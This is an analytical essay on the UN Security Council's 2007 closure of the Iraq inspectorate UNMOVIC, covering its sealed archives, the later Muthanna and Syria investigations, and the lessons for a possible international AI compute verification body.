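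He also asked what would become of the rules that were still formally valid, especially the 1996 system under which exporting countries reported dual-use goods bound for Iraq. The Council did not answer this in the resolution, so exporters apparently still had to notify the inspectors even though the inspectors' mandate had ended.

### Who wanted a UN finding first

Fourteen members voted for the resolution, none voted against it and Russia abstained. The whole meeting took 80 minutes.

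Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, said the flaw in the process was that UNMOVIC would not certify that the Iraqi disarmament file could be closed. He listed the missiles that inspectors had not been able to destroy and the unclear fate of sites they had once monitored. He also complained that the resolution did not make clear whether Iraq had possessed banned weapons in March 2003. Russia had repeatedly asked the sponsors to submit the relevant parts of the Duelfer report to the Council, but they had preferred not to. An honest answer would have embarrassed both sponsors, who had invaded Iraq on the claim that it had such weapons. Russia may have welcomed that embarrassment, but the question was still a proper one for the Council after 16 years of work on Iraq's disarmament.

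Russia could have vetoed the resolution. According to a news report reposted by DefenceTalk, a military news site, Churkin accepted that UNMOVIC no longer served a purpose and said Russia did not block the text because the sponsors had met enough of its requirements.

South Africa and Indonesia voted in favour with reservations. Dumisani Kumalo, the South African ambassador, would have preferred to end the mandate on the basis of a UN report. He also said the resolution did not make clear what would happen to the sensitive archives or the roster of experts. Indonesia's representative would have liked a technical assessment of how much the remaining issues mattered, though he understood how hard it would be to verify them all.

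These two requests were more realistic than Russia's. UNMOVIC could not have certified Iraq's disarmament in 2007, because it had not been inside the country for four years and had just said that it could not settle the open questions. But it could have written down which of those questions still mattered and why. Perricos had already done that work for the College. The Council could have asked for the assessment in writing, with sensitive details removed, and given the public a UN judgement to compare with the American one.

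The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, argued that the work was done. Citing the Iraq Survey Group, he said there was no longer "any reason to believe" that significant quantities of Saddam-era weapons remained undiscovered. He said coalition troops were still finding old, abandoned chemical munitions and were dealing with them alongside the Iraqi government. The American and British foreign ministers, Condoleezza Rice and Margaret Beckett, were a little more guarded in the annexed letter, writing that "all appropriate steps" had been taken to secure or eliminate Iraq's "known" weapons and programmes.

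Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, made a different case. He said that for some time neither inspectorate had been able to contribute to disarmament, so it was better to help Iraq meet its treaty obligations itself. "We are not closing the file", he said, only "changing the approach". His description of UNMOVIC's position was accurate, but he did not mention that this was partly because the coalition, which included Britain, had kept it out of Iraq.

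Iraq's ambassador, Hamid al-Bayati, thanked Perricos but said he had "concentrated mostly on the past". Al-Bayati called the vote the end of "an appalling chapter" and, according to the same news report, said that UNMOVIC had been costing Iraq around $1 million a month. China's representative, Li Kexin, recalled that one of the experts China had recommended had died in UNMOVIC's service. China voted to close UNMOVIC because Iraq's elected government had asked for it to be closed.

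Jean-Marc de La Sablière, the French ambassador, gave the most careful defence of the decision. He credited the UN inspections with eliminating Saddam's weapons programmes, conceded that some issues were unresolved, and judged the remaining uncertainty low. Even so, he thought the Council could no longer justify an exceptional monitoring regime over a sovereign state with a democratic government. His argument rested more on the change of government than on how fully Iraq's weapons had been accounted for. It is the best reply to Perricos's point about monitoring, because the UN had watched Iraq closely on account of rulers who had built these weapons, used them and lied about them, and those rulers had gone. The argument does not address the armed groups that worried Perricos in 2007, but a long-term plan for monitoring factories would not have done much about them either.

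### Winding up the office

The Secretary-General reported on 27 September, two days before his deadline. UNMOVIC closed because of a political decision, well before its money ran out. By November the UN had sent $25.1 million to the Development Fund for Iraq, on top of larger transfers in earlier years, and had set aside another $12 million for outstanding bills, archiving and the disposal of property. Those two sums would have paid for about three more years at UNMOVIC's recent budget of roughly $12 million a year.

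Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) raised the question of whether Iraq's money should pay for the archiving. The Council decided in November that Iraq would bear the cost and that anything left of the $12 million would go to the Development Fund.

Besides its documents, UNMOVIC held property that included cameras and, according to the Arms Control Association, missile engines. Council members wanted Iraq to receive everything that was neither sensitive nor under export controls, and asked the Secretary-General to consult the original seller or donor about the rest. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, Iraq had first refusal on much of the unrestricted equipment. The IAEA was to take surveillance cameras, and the OPCW was to receive some items.

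UNMOVIC had about 60 people in New York in 2005 and 16 by February 2008. Most of their contracts ended when it formally closed on 29 February. Three support staff stayed for another three months. The Council had asked for monthly updates on the closure and quarterly ones on spending. The Secretary-General did not provide the monthly updates, but he sent a final account on 9 June 2008.

UNMOVIC's roster of trained personnel lapsed when it closed. Perricos put the roster at 380 people, while the Herald reported about 350, in 63 countries. UNMOVIC had trained them in 39 courses, but they had contracts only while on assignment. After the closure they had no tie to the UN, and nobody else had the authority to call them up. In the preamble to Resolution 1762, the Council noted the roster's existence and encouraged governments to "maintain similar expertise". This returned the responsibility to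 states, although UNMOVIC had been designed to depend on them less.

Perricos hoped the UN would not lose these people. The Secretary-General wrote in his final account that the international community could benefit from practical ways of preserving their experience, but he proposed none, and the plans for a permanent inspectorate had already failed. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesman, told The Herald that the roster "will wither". Brian Mullady, a former US Army colonel who had travelled as far as Nepal and Seoul to recruit for it, also regretted its loss but admitted that paying for a successor was a difficult question.

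Buchanan gave an example of knowledge that takes years to acquire. Early in the inspections, the UN sent leading weapons inspectors to a plant that Iraq said made single-cell protein, which is grown from microbes. He said experts in single-cell protein would have seen within five minutes that the plant was not laid out to make it. Inspectors had also learned not to judge an Iraqi plant by its safety equipment, because Iraq did without the containment that other countries would have installed.

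### The vial in the filing cabinet

On 30 August 2007, two months after the vote, the UN raised an alarm over possibly dangerous chemicals on its premises in New York. UN inspectors had apparently brought the material out of Iraq in 1996. The Herald later reported that staff clearing out a filing cabinet had found a vial of fluid, which they feared was phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. The fluid turned out to be a harmless solvent.

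Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, started an investigation anyway, and on 10 September he appointed a fact-finding panel to report by the end of October. He had good reason to investigate. UNMOVIC had spent years asking Iraq to account for small quantities of chemicals, yet in 2007 the people in charge of the vial did not know what it was. If the date of 1996 is right, UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC had held it for 11 years. Both inspectorates had long kept poor track of their papers, and the vial suggested that they had also kept poor track of at least some of their samples.

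The false alarm also made Council members pay more attention to the wider question of where the inspectors' material would go. Security Council Report expected members to take the Secretary-General's September report seriously because of the alarm. In November members asked for a briefing on how the UN would improve the physical security of the archives. By June 2008 the UN had strengthened the perimeter of the building that housed the archives and was creating a secure storage area inside for UNMOVIC's records.

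### Thirty years, sixty years

The archive came to some 8,500 folders in over 1,200 boxes, along with 400 gigabytes of mapping data. The Herald estimated that the box files would stretch for 1.5 km if laid end to end, and there were hundreds of audio and video tapes as well. The material fell into several groups that called for secrecy on different grounds:

- Iraq's declarations, its purchasing documents and the inspectors' reports could help somebody make weapons. Among them were the cookbooks for VX and for turning anthrax into a weapon.
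- Intelligence reports, aerial pictures and notices of exports to Iraq had come from governments in confidence.
- Other papers named people, companies and countries that had supplied Iraq.

The Security Council and the Secretary-General worked out the periods of secrecy in the year after Resolution 1762, which had not fixed any. The Secretary-General asked for guidance in September 2007, the Council replied in its *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), and he described the resulting arrangements in his final account.

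| Question | Secretary-General, September 2007 | Security Council, November 2007 | Secretary-General, June 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should the papers stay closed? | Asked how long to seal the bulk of the archive | Suggested 30 years for "confidential" papers and 60 for "strictly confidential" ones | Adopted these periods for the sensitive weapons information |
| Should anyone see them earlier? | Asked whether to allow it in specific cases | Supported it, case by case, for states and relevant international organisations | Planned for exceptional requests |
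| Who should advise on such requests? | Asked whether to designate a unit in the Secretariat | Suggested an ad hoc committee of three, which he would nominate and the Council approve | Planned a standing committee of three senior UN officials |

In their letter, Council members approved the overall archiving procedure but used only the word "suggest" for the restriction periods and the committee. Security Council Report later overstated this by writing that the Council had "requested" the restrictions. The difference was small in practice because the Secretary-General adopted the suggested periods. But he changed the committee, which would be permanent and have one official each from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments.

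On 31 July 2009 the Secretary-General issued a bulletin on UNMOVIC's records, ST/SGB/2009/12, which the UN staff handbook lists as active (United Nations, 2009). Such bulletins are internal UN rules that bind its officials, so this one, rather than the Council's letter, is the authority on the exact terms of access.

The periods began on 1 March 2008, the day after UNMOVIC closed, regardless of a document's age. Confidential papers stay closed until at least 1 March 2038 and strictly confidential ones until at least 1 March 2068. An inspection report from August 1991 would be 46 years old by the first date and 76 by the second.

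Even then the papers are not released automatically. Under the Council's rules, the Secretary-General reviews them every five years once the period has ended, and consults any government that supplied the information in confidence. The Council did not say whether the first review should happen at once or up to five years later. After a review, he may recommend release under a non-objection procedure, which means the papers are released unless a Council member objects. Any of the 15 members, including those elected for two-year terms, could therefore block a release.

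Early access works the same way. The committee considers why a government or an organisation such as the IAEA, the OPCW or the UN Environment Programme wants to see a document, and under the Council's scheme the committee's recommendation passes unless a member objects. An obvious use would be cleaning up contaminated sites such as Muthanna. The Council did not mention scholars or journalists, who would presumably have to find a government or international body willing to apply.

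These rules are much stricter than the UN's usual ones. Under the classification rules of the United Nations (2007), officials ordinarily review a record for possible release before they hand it over to the archives. According to the United Nations Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*, records normally open after 20 years unless they are strictly confidential. A confidential letter from 1991 would therefore normally have opened in 2011, 27 years before the date that applies to one in UNMOVIC's archives.

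### Was so much secrecy necessary?

Sealing the archives was plainly justified for the cookbooks. A working method for making VX will be as dangerous in 2068 as it was in 1991, and even 60 years may be too short for such papers. The promises to governments also deserved respect, since a future inspectorate would find it harder to get intelligence if the UN had broken its word. Companies like the former suppliers that had helped with the VX case might stay silent next time if they expected the UN to publish their names.

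But much of what a later inspectorate would want to know is of little use to a weapon-maker. A hypothetical report on a 1996 visit to a fermenter plant might contain a drawing of the equipment, the name of an Iraqi engineer and a page on how guards delayed the team at the gate. Only the drawing could help somebody make a weapon. The engineer might need protection for his lifetime. The page about the guards would be useful to someone designing inspections, and the UN could release it without much risk. If the whole report carries one classification, the page about the guards stays closed along with the drawing.

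The inspectors knew how to separate such material, because they had just done it for their compendium, but doing the same for 8,500 folders was a much larger job. Buchanan told the Arms Control Association that sensitive information was scattered through the archive, so nobody could lock up a few boxes and open the rest. A shrinking staff had eight months between the vote and the closure, and every extra month cost Iraq money. Closing nearly everything was the safe choice, and with that timetable probably the only practical one. If the Council had cared more about learning from the inspections, it could have kept a few specialists on for another year or two to prepare a public set of inspection reports, staff instructions and correspondence about access.

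The delay will also make the eventual review harder. The UN will need specialists, preferably ones who know the Iraqi programmes, to judge whether a paragraph could help somebody make a weapon. In 2007 it still employed some, including Peter Prosser, who had headed the biological analysis section and stayed to help with the archive. He told The Herald that the work was "almost like going to your own funeral". An inspector who was 40 when the inspections began in 1991 will be 87 when the first papers come up for review. Officials who don't know the programmes will have reason to keep anything doubtful closed for another five years.

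Until at least 2038, most outsiders have to rely on what the inspectors chose to publish. In the compendium, the inspectors are unusually frank about mistakes, but readers cannot check their account against the site reports and interview notes it is based on.

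## What became of the records and the inspectors, 2008–2026

No public record shows that anyone has obtained early access to UNMOVIC's sealed archives, but a government could have done so without the public knowing. When the UN Security Council set out in 2007 how states and international organisations could apply for access, it asked for each recommendation on an application to go to its members and said nothing about publishing requests or decisions. The UN Archives are closed to outside researchers until at least 2028, though they still give priority to requests from UN staff and national delegations.

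The inspectors are as hard to trace as the records, because there is no published account of what those on the roster did after UNMOVIC closed. Former UNSCOM staff went on to work for the UN, the OPCW and the IAEA, and some of UNMOVIC's people probably did the same. A better test of whether UNMOVIC's expertise was lost is what happened when it was needed, first in Iraq and then in Syria.

### The bunkers at Muthanna

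The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Iraq on 12 February 2009, according to the OPCW (2010). Iraq then had to declare any chemical weapons left on its territory and plan their destruction. Bunkers 13 and 41 at Muthanna, which UNSCOM had sealed, were the hardest part.

A leaked American cable, US Embassy The Hague's *CWC* (2009), describes how Iraq prepared its first presentation to the OPCW that April. Mohammed al-Sharaa, the head of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, referred several times to the hundreds of UNSCOM destruction certificates Iraq had on file. The American delegates replied that a certificate did not necessarily mean that destruction had met the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition. Iraq might therefore have to do more work on factories that UNSCOM had already dealt with.

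The certificates did not help with the bunkers. Al-Sharaa said Iraq did not know how to identify or destroy the bunkers' contents, and his delegation doubted it could write a destruction plan without first finding out what they were. The UN had sealed UNMOVIC's archive a year earlier, and both Iraq and the OPCW were entitled to ask for the inspectors' files on Muthanna. No public record shows whether either did. The files might not have been enough, since UNMOVIC had lost track of the contents by 2007.

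In November 2011 the United States hosted 38 experts from Iraq, Germany, Britain, the OPCW and its own government to discuss the problem. Iraq's *Progress Report on the Preparation of the Destruction Plan* (2012) does not say whether any of them had been UN inspectors. The experts agreed that nobody could safely enter bunker 13, mainly because loose fuzes and warhead parts might explode. Iraq favoured filling it with liquid concrete. It had set aside about $55 million for the two bunkers and built a camp for 100 workers 17 km away.

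Iraq (2014) told the OPCW that it had planned to begin destruction at the end of that year. But on 11 June Islamic State seized Muthanna, and Iraq reported looting there to the UN. According to Middle East Eye, the last major report on the site, which UN inspectors completed in 2004, described about 2,500 degraded rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin. The Trench's *Threat posed by Islamic State's capture of Iraq's Muthanna CW site*, a specialist's assessment, used UNSCOM's and UNMOVIC's findings to conclude that any remaining sarin had almost certainly decayed too far to be useful. Mustard agent lasts longer, but inspectors had found that it too had degraded, and that gas built up inside the old shells could ignite if anyone drilled into them.

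The inspectors' published work was therefore still useful six years after UNMOVIC closed, and nobody needed to unseal the archive to use it. Work on the bunkers finally began in 2017. In March 2018 the OPCW certified that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical weapons remnants, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

The OPCW also gained access to some records that UNMOVIC had never seen. In September 2009 its staff visited the United States and Britain, at their invitation, to review files on suspected chemical munitions that the two countries had recovered in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. OPCW's *Reports of the Technical Secretariat for the Purpose of Reviewing Documentation* (2014) made the results available to all member states after press reports had drawn attention to the munitions. The OPCW had an advantage over UNMOVIC because both governments had joined its treaty, but the visits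 also came after the political argument over UNMOVIC had ended.

### How the Secretary-General's power works

UNMOVIC's closure left the UN with an older and much narrower means of investigation, called the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In 1987 the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General the power to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Security Council endorsed this power in 1988.

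Any UN member can ask for an investigation if it presents convincing evidence of an attack. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to launch one, as PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, explains. No permanent member can veto the decision. He then assembles a team from a roster of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team collects samples, interviews witnesses and reports to him.

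The procedures for the Secretary-General's investigations of alleged chemical and biological weapons use date from 1990. In 2007, the year the Security Council abolished UNMOVIC, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which administers the mechanism, held two expert meetings to update the biological guidance. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the mechanism "is not a standing investigative body".

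The biggest difference is that UNMOVIC could search for a hidden anthrax plant, whereas the Secretary-General's investigators have a mandate only once somebody alleges that a weapon has been used. They also have no equivalent of UNMOVIC's legal right to enter any site in Iraq without notice. A former UNMOVIC inspector can join the roster only if a government nominates them.

### Sellström's mission to Syria, 2013

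On 19 March 2013 Syria's government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on the opposition. A week later Ban Ki-moon appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish specialist in the medical effects of chemical weapons, to lead the investigation. Sellström had been a chief inspector for UNSCOM. He had also advised the chairs of the UN bodies that disarmed Iraq, according to UN News' *Ban appoints Swedish scientist to lead probe into alleged chemical weapons use* (2013), and had worked with UNMOVIC, according to MTV Lebanon's *Swedish scientist to head U.N. Syria chemical weapons probe*.

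Sellström's appointment is the clearest example of the Iraq inspections supplying expertise for a later investigation, but most of that expertise came from UNSCOM. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, he writes that he had no inspection training when he joined UNSCOM and learned mainly on the job. He does not mention any work for UNMOVIC or say whether his team in Syria used UNMOVIC's files, methods or former staff.

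Sellström expected to start work in Syria within about a week, but his team did not arrive until August. He explained to Lund (2014, *Searching for the Smoking Gun*) that other governments had reported attacks elsewhere in Syria, and that Ban would send the team to Khan al-Assal only if it could also visit some of those places. Syria refused to let unfriendly states influence where inspectors went on its territory.

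On 21 August, just after the team arrived in Syria, somebody fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The inspectors had to wait again while Ban sent Angela Kane, the head of UNODA, to negotiate. They reached the area on 26 August. Sellström found the second delay "more suggestive" than the first, though he allowed for innocent explanations such as the danger to his team.

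The mission established that sarin had been used, but its mandate did not include identifying the attacker. Sellström told Lund that he could not have done so from the evidence anyway. His team had not been able to compare the sarin from Ghouta with Syria's official stocks.

The main political decision came before Sellström delivered his preliminary report on 16 September. Two days earlier the United States, which had threatened to attack Syria, had agreed with Russia that Syria must give up its chemical weapons. Sellström later wrote that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention "following our investigation", but the dates suggest that the threat of force mattered more, as it had when Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002. The OPCW then found 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in Syria and oversaw their removal and destruction, at first through a joint mission with the UN.

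### Two ways to end an investigation

Chemical attacks in Syria continued, mostly with chlorine. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible, a task Sellström's mission had not been given. Its investigators found that the Syrian government had dropped chlorine from helicopters in 2014 and 2015, and had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also attributed two mustard attacks to Islamic State.

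Sellström served as a senior scientific adviser and influenced the investigators' analysis and standards of evidence. They tested several explanations of each attack against samples, interviews, satellite images and intelligence. But Sellström recalled that some investigators thought the culprit was obvious from the start and refused to consider alternatives.

The joint investigation also lacked the permanent, trained staff that UNMOVIC had kept in New York. The Council authorized it for one year and then renewed it for another, and each time it took months to become fully operational. Sellström estimated that it did about six months of effective work under each mandate, which adds up to about a year of the 27 months it existed. A core staff like UNMOVIC's would probably have shortened the delays, although UNMOVIC itself was unable to inspect anything for most of its existence.

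Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in autumn 2017. Sellström blamed a disinformation campaign for destroying trust in the investigation. He was defending work he had taken part in, but he also criticized his own colleagues, which makes his account more credible.

| | UNMOVIC | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mandate | No expiry date | One year, renewed once |
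| How it ended | The Council voted to close it in 2007 | The mandate ran out in 2017 |
| What one permanent member could do with a veto | Keep it open | Shut it down |
| Position before it ended | Four years without access to Iraq | Still investigating attacks |
| When its confidential papers come up for review | 2038 | 2047 |
| When its strictly confidential papers come up for review | 2068 | 2077 |

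UNMOVIC's mandate had no expiry date, so it survived four years of American opposition, though it had little useful work to do. The joint investigation still had plenty of work, but its mandate was temporary, and a single veto was enough to end it. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have had to win a Council vote to close the investigation, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. But Russia might have blocked an open-ended mandate in 2015, so the Council may have had to choose between a temporary body and none.

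The UN reused the closure periods from UNMOVIC's archive for the records of its joint investigation with the OPCW. In *Records and archives of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2019), the Secretary-General closed the investigation's confidential papers for 30 years and its strictly confidential ones for 60. But he made early access simpler. Under the Security Council's 2007 scheme for UNMOVIC, any Council member could block a request. For the joint investigation, the Secretary-General decides each request on UNODA's recommendation, after consulting any government or organisation that supplied the information.

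The 2019 rules also let UNODA ask former investigators for advice on a request, since the people who understand a sealed archive eventually leave. UNODA must consider the safety of individuals and whether the papers could help or harm an investigation by the competent authorities, so the United Nations evidently expected that prosecutors might need the papers. As with UNMOVIC's archive, no public record shows whether anybody has obtained early access.

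### What the UN can investigate in 2026

The OPCW is now mainly responsible for chemical weapons. It has permanent inspectors, and all but four states had joined its treaty when Sellström wrote in 2021. For biological weapons, the UN still relies on the Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use. Sellström described this mechanism as "relatively naked" because it lacks permanent staff, accredited laboratories and logistical support. He knew of no international instrument for finding a secret biological weapons programme.

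The roster had 660 qualified experts in December 2025 and 649 the following July, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). UNMOVIC had trained fewer than 400. But the newsletter's July issue named a support team of only five, including the head of UNODA's weapons of mass destruction branch. UNMOVIC had employed 50 to 60 people in New York even when it had no access to Iraq.

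The experts do train together. UNODA's *3rd training course on 'Biological Crime Scene Management' held for UNSGM experts* (2025) describes a five-day course in Brindisi, Italy, run by UNODA with the police organisation INTERPOL and Canada's national microbiology laboratory. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence research institute, reported on a study of a full-scale field exercise held in Berlin in 2022. The exercise tested how quickly a mission could deploy. A government unwilling to let inspectors in had delayed Sellström, and an exercise in Germany could not test for that.

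The biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and its members are discussing that gap in a working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven subjects. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by CBW Events, a website that covers the talks, recorded that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February 2026. In August 2026 the group again adopted only a procedural report, and by the end of that month its draft was in its seventh revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has to report to a conference of the treaty's members in 2027. CBW Events (2026) counted ten working days left that August, after more than 50 in the previous years. Even if the group agrees on a text,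 governments would still have to negotiate any inspectorate and pay for it.

In his essay for SIPRI, Ekéus proposed a permanent Security Council body that could investigate the production of biological weapons as well as their use, but he did not mention missiles. There is no public record of the UN having anyone able to inspect a missile programme since UNMOVIC closed. The Council has appointed panels of experts to monitor particular sanctions, but an undated vacancy notice for its Iran panel on UNjobnet describes an analyst's job of collating, assessing and filing information.

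## What a short-lived mandate would cost an AI verification body

Several groups of researchers have recently worked out how an international inspectorate might check compliance with limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have not created one, so its founders could still decide how long it should last, who should pay for it and who should inherit its files. The Security Council left most of these matters open when it created UNMOVIC, and the UN lost a good deal as a result. But UNMOVIC was not designed to be temporary, and the losses also had other causes.

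### Four causes of loss

The Security Council gave UNMOVIC a mandate for Iraq alone, so once other governments trusted Iraq's new rulers, those rulers could reasonably ask the Council to close it. A verification body for an AI agreement with many members would be less likely to be closed this way, because it would still have other countries to inspect after a change of government in one.

Losing access damaged the inspections more than anything in the mandate did. Iraq kept UN inspectors out after December 1998, and the United States and its allies did the same after the invasion of March 2003. A longer guaranteed term would not have changed either decision.

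UNMOVIC depended on the temporary oil-for-food programme for its money. An Acronym Institute article warned that UNMOVIC might "linger on, atrophying" as key staff left and the oil money ran out. The money outlasted the organisation, but because it came from Iraqi oil sales, Iraq had a financial reason to want the inspectors gone.

The Security Council abolished UNMOVIC more than four years after its final inspection. As a result, the UN lost a trained staff, a roster of inspectors and the everyday use of the files, but inspections had already stopped. Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, had no expiry date, so a fixed term cannot explain either the end of inspections or the abolition.

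### Where seven and a half years went

UNMOVIC existed for 2,751 days, from 17 December 1999 to 29 June 2007. Its inspections lasted 111 days, counting the first and last, or about 4% of that time.

| Dates | Length | Inspections in Iraq | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1998 to 17 December 1999 | 12 months | None | Iraq's refusal and a divided Council |
| 17 December 1999 to 27 November 2002 | 35 months | None | Iraq's refusal |
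| 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003 | 111 days | 731 | The threat of war had opened Iraq |
| 17 March 2003 to 29 June 2007 | 51 months | None | War, then American and later Iraqi opposition |

Iraq went without UN weapons inspections for 47 months before UNMOVIC's first visit. After UNMOVIC closed, the UN sealed most of the inspectorate's files for 30 years or more.

The first wait was partly useful. Findlay wrote in Arms Control Today that UNMOVIC used the years before 2002 "to great advantage", and detection equipment became smaller, faster and more accurate during that time. The second wait is harder to justify. Iraq's ambassador put the cost at $1 million a month, which comes to about $51 million in total. UNMOVIC produced a valuable history of Iraq's weapons programmes in that period, but by February 2007 it had only two local employees left in Baghdad (UNMOVIC 2007).

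Both gaps were longer than Iraq would have needed to rearm. Khalilzad, the American ambassador, told the UN Security Council in 2007 that Iraq could have started an elementary biological programme in a month or less, and made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months and nerve agents within two years. Iraq did none of this between 1998 and 2002, but nobody outside the country could be sure of that at the time.

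### What an AI inspectorate would check

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, a process called inference. Most verification proposals focus on the chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories and are easier to track than data or algorithms.

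*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work much as the inspectors in Iraq did. An inspectorate would check that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and would look for undeclared uses in known data centres or on hidden chips. The evidence could come from security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services.

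The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard advanced AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

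*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which came out of a research event at Uppsala University, proposes a more institutional plan, with a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. The organisation would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand inspections of a violator with a powerful protector.

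UNMOVIC does not appear to be a model for any of the leading proposals. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors never mention it. They worked from a database of 33 treaties, whereas UNMOVIC was created by a Security Council resolution. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on the OPCW and the American-Russian START treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) does discuss Iraq, but as a country whose secret nuclear programme got far before anyone noticed. Applying UNMOVIC's lost time to AI is therefore an inference that combines the Iraqi dates with these proposals' technical estimates, a comparison the proposals do not make.

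### A limit on training after 47 months

Inspectors who returned to Iraq in 2002 could still apply the 150 km limit on missile range set in 1991, because that range mattered as much as it had before. A limit on AI training computation would become outdated sooner. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve.

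At that rate, the compute requirement would fall about 74-fold over 47 months. The draft treaty bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that needed that much when inspectors left would need only about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP when they returned, which is not far above the level at which monitoring begins. The requirement would fall below that level after a little over 50 months, and UNMOVIC's second gap lasted 51 months. The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection.

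These figures illustrate the risk and are not a forecast, because the rate is a historical average and progress comes in jumps. One new model design, the transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, which should slow the trend if states obeyed. But inspectors would enforce that ban partly by interviewing researchers and checking which training methods they used, and this work would end with the mandate.

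Rules can also go out of date in much less than four years. In October 2023 the US government ordered companies to report AI training runs above a set amount of computation. In 2024 OpenAI introduced its o-series models, which improved their answers by using more computation when answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation. The government revoked the order in January 2025, after 15 months, which is less than half the time UNMOVIC waited for its first inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) dates the order and its revocation, and lists computation at the answering stage among the loopholes in such thresholds.

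Baker and his co-authors set out to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a 47-month gap in inspections, like the one in Iraq, would leave a country time for a series of forbidden training runs. Inspectors might also be unable to undo the damage when they returned. UNMOVIC could order Iraq to crush the Al Samoud 2 missiles and then count the wreckage itself. Inspectors who discovered a forbidden model could have its weights deleted from one data centre, but would struggle to prove that no copy existed elsewhere.

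### Losing track of the chips

UNMOVIC (2006) wrote that import monitoring in Iraq had given "a high degree of confidence" that nobody was diverting dual-use goods to weapons. After four years without access, UNMOVIC could not say where thousands of the items were.

The AI counterpart would be a chip registry. Ansari describes one that would give every advanced chip an identity and track it from the factory to its destruction. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapts the IAEA's inventory lists, on which a nuclear plant lists all its material. Under her version, a data centre would confidentially list its chips, servers and networking equipment. She rates the idea as hard to achieve for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

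Such a record could become unreliable much faster than UNMOVIC's did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers sealing verified chips in a shipping container that reports continuously to the other side. If the container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, its owner would have to bring it in for reinspection. The paper also notes that chips often fail, and that replacing one without an inspector present would cast doubt on the equipment around it. An inspector could recognise a fermenter after four years, but a rack of chips that engineers had repaired dozens of times without supervision would probably need a completely new inspection.

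Outside observation could fill only part of the gap. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other uses such as climate modelling. UNMOVIC's analysts faced a similar limit when they looked at the roofs of rebuilt missile factories.

Scher and his co-authors argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total, so the loss would remain serious even if new chips soon outnumbered the missing ones. The supply chain might also change during a gap. A registry relies on there being few plants that make advanced chips, and in 2023 there were fewer than two dozen. If production spread while the inspectorate was closed, its successor could not rebuild the record just from a few factories' sales.

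### Equipment that takes longer than the mandate

Some of the most useful instruments do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with the seven and a half that UNMOVIC lasted. An AI inspectorate with the same lifespan might close just as its main equipment was coming into use. Harack and his co-authors are more optimistic. They think five years of serious effort would make rules for data centres verifiable, partly with hardware that already exists.

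In the meantime, inspectors would depend more on people. Ansari finds that visits to data centres need no new technology, and Baker and his co-authors think that interviews and whistleblower schemes could start with little preparation. But fear kept most Iraqi scientists from speaking to UNMOVIC in private. An AI engineer thinking of reporting an employer or a government would have a similar worry if the inspectorate might close in a few years, because it might not exist when the engineer needed the protection it had promised.

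### Inspectors with better offers

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service.

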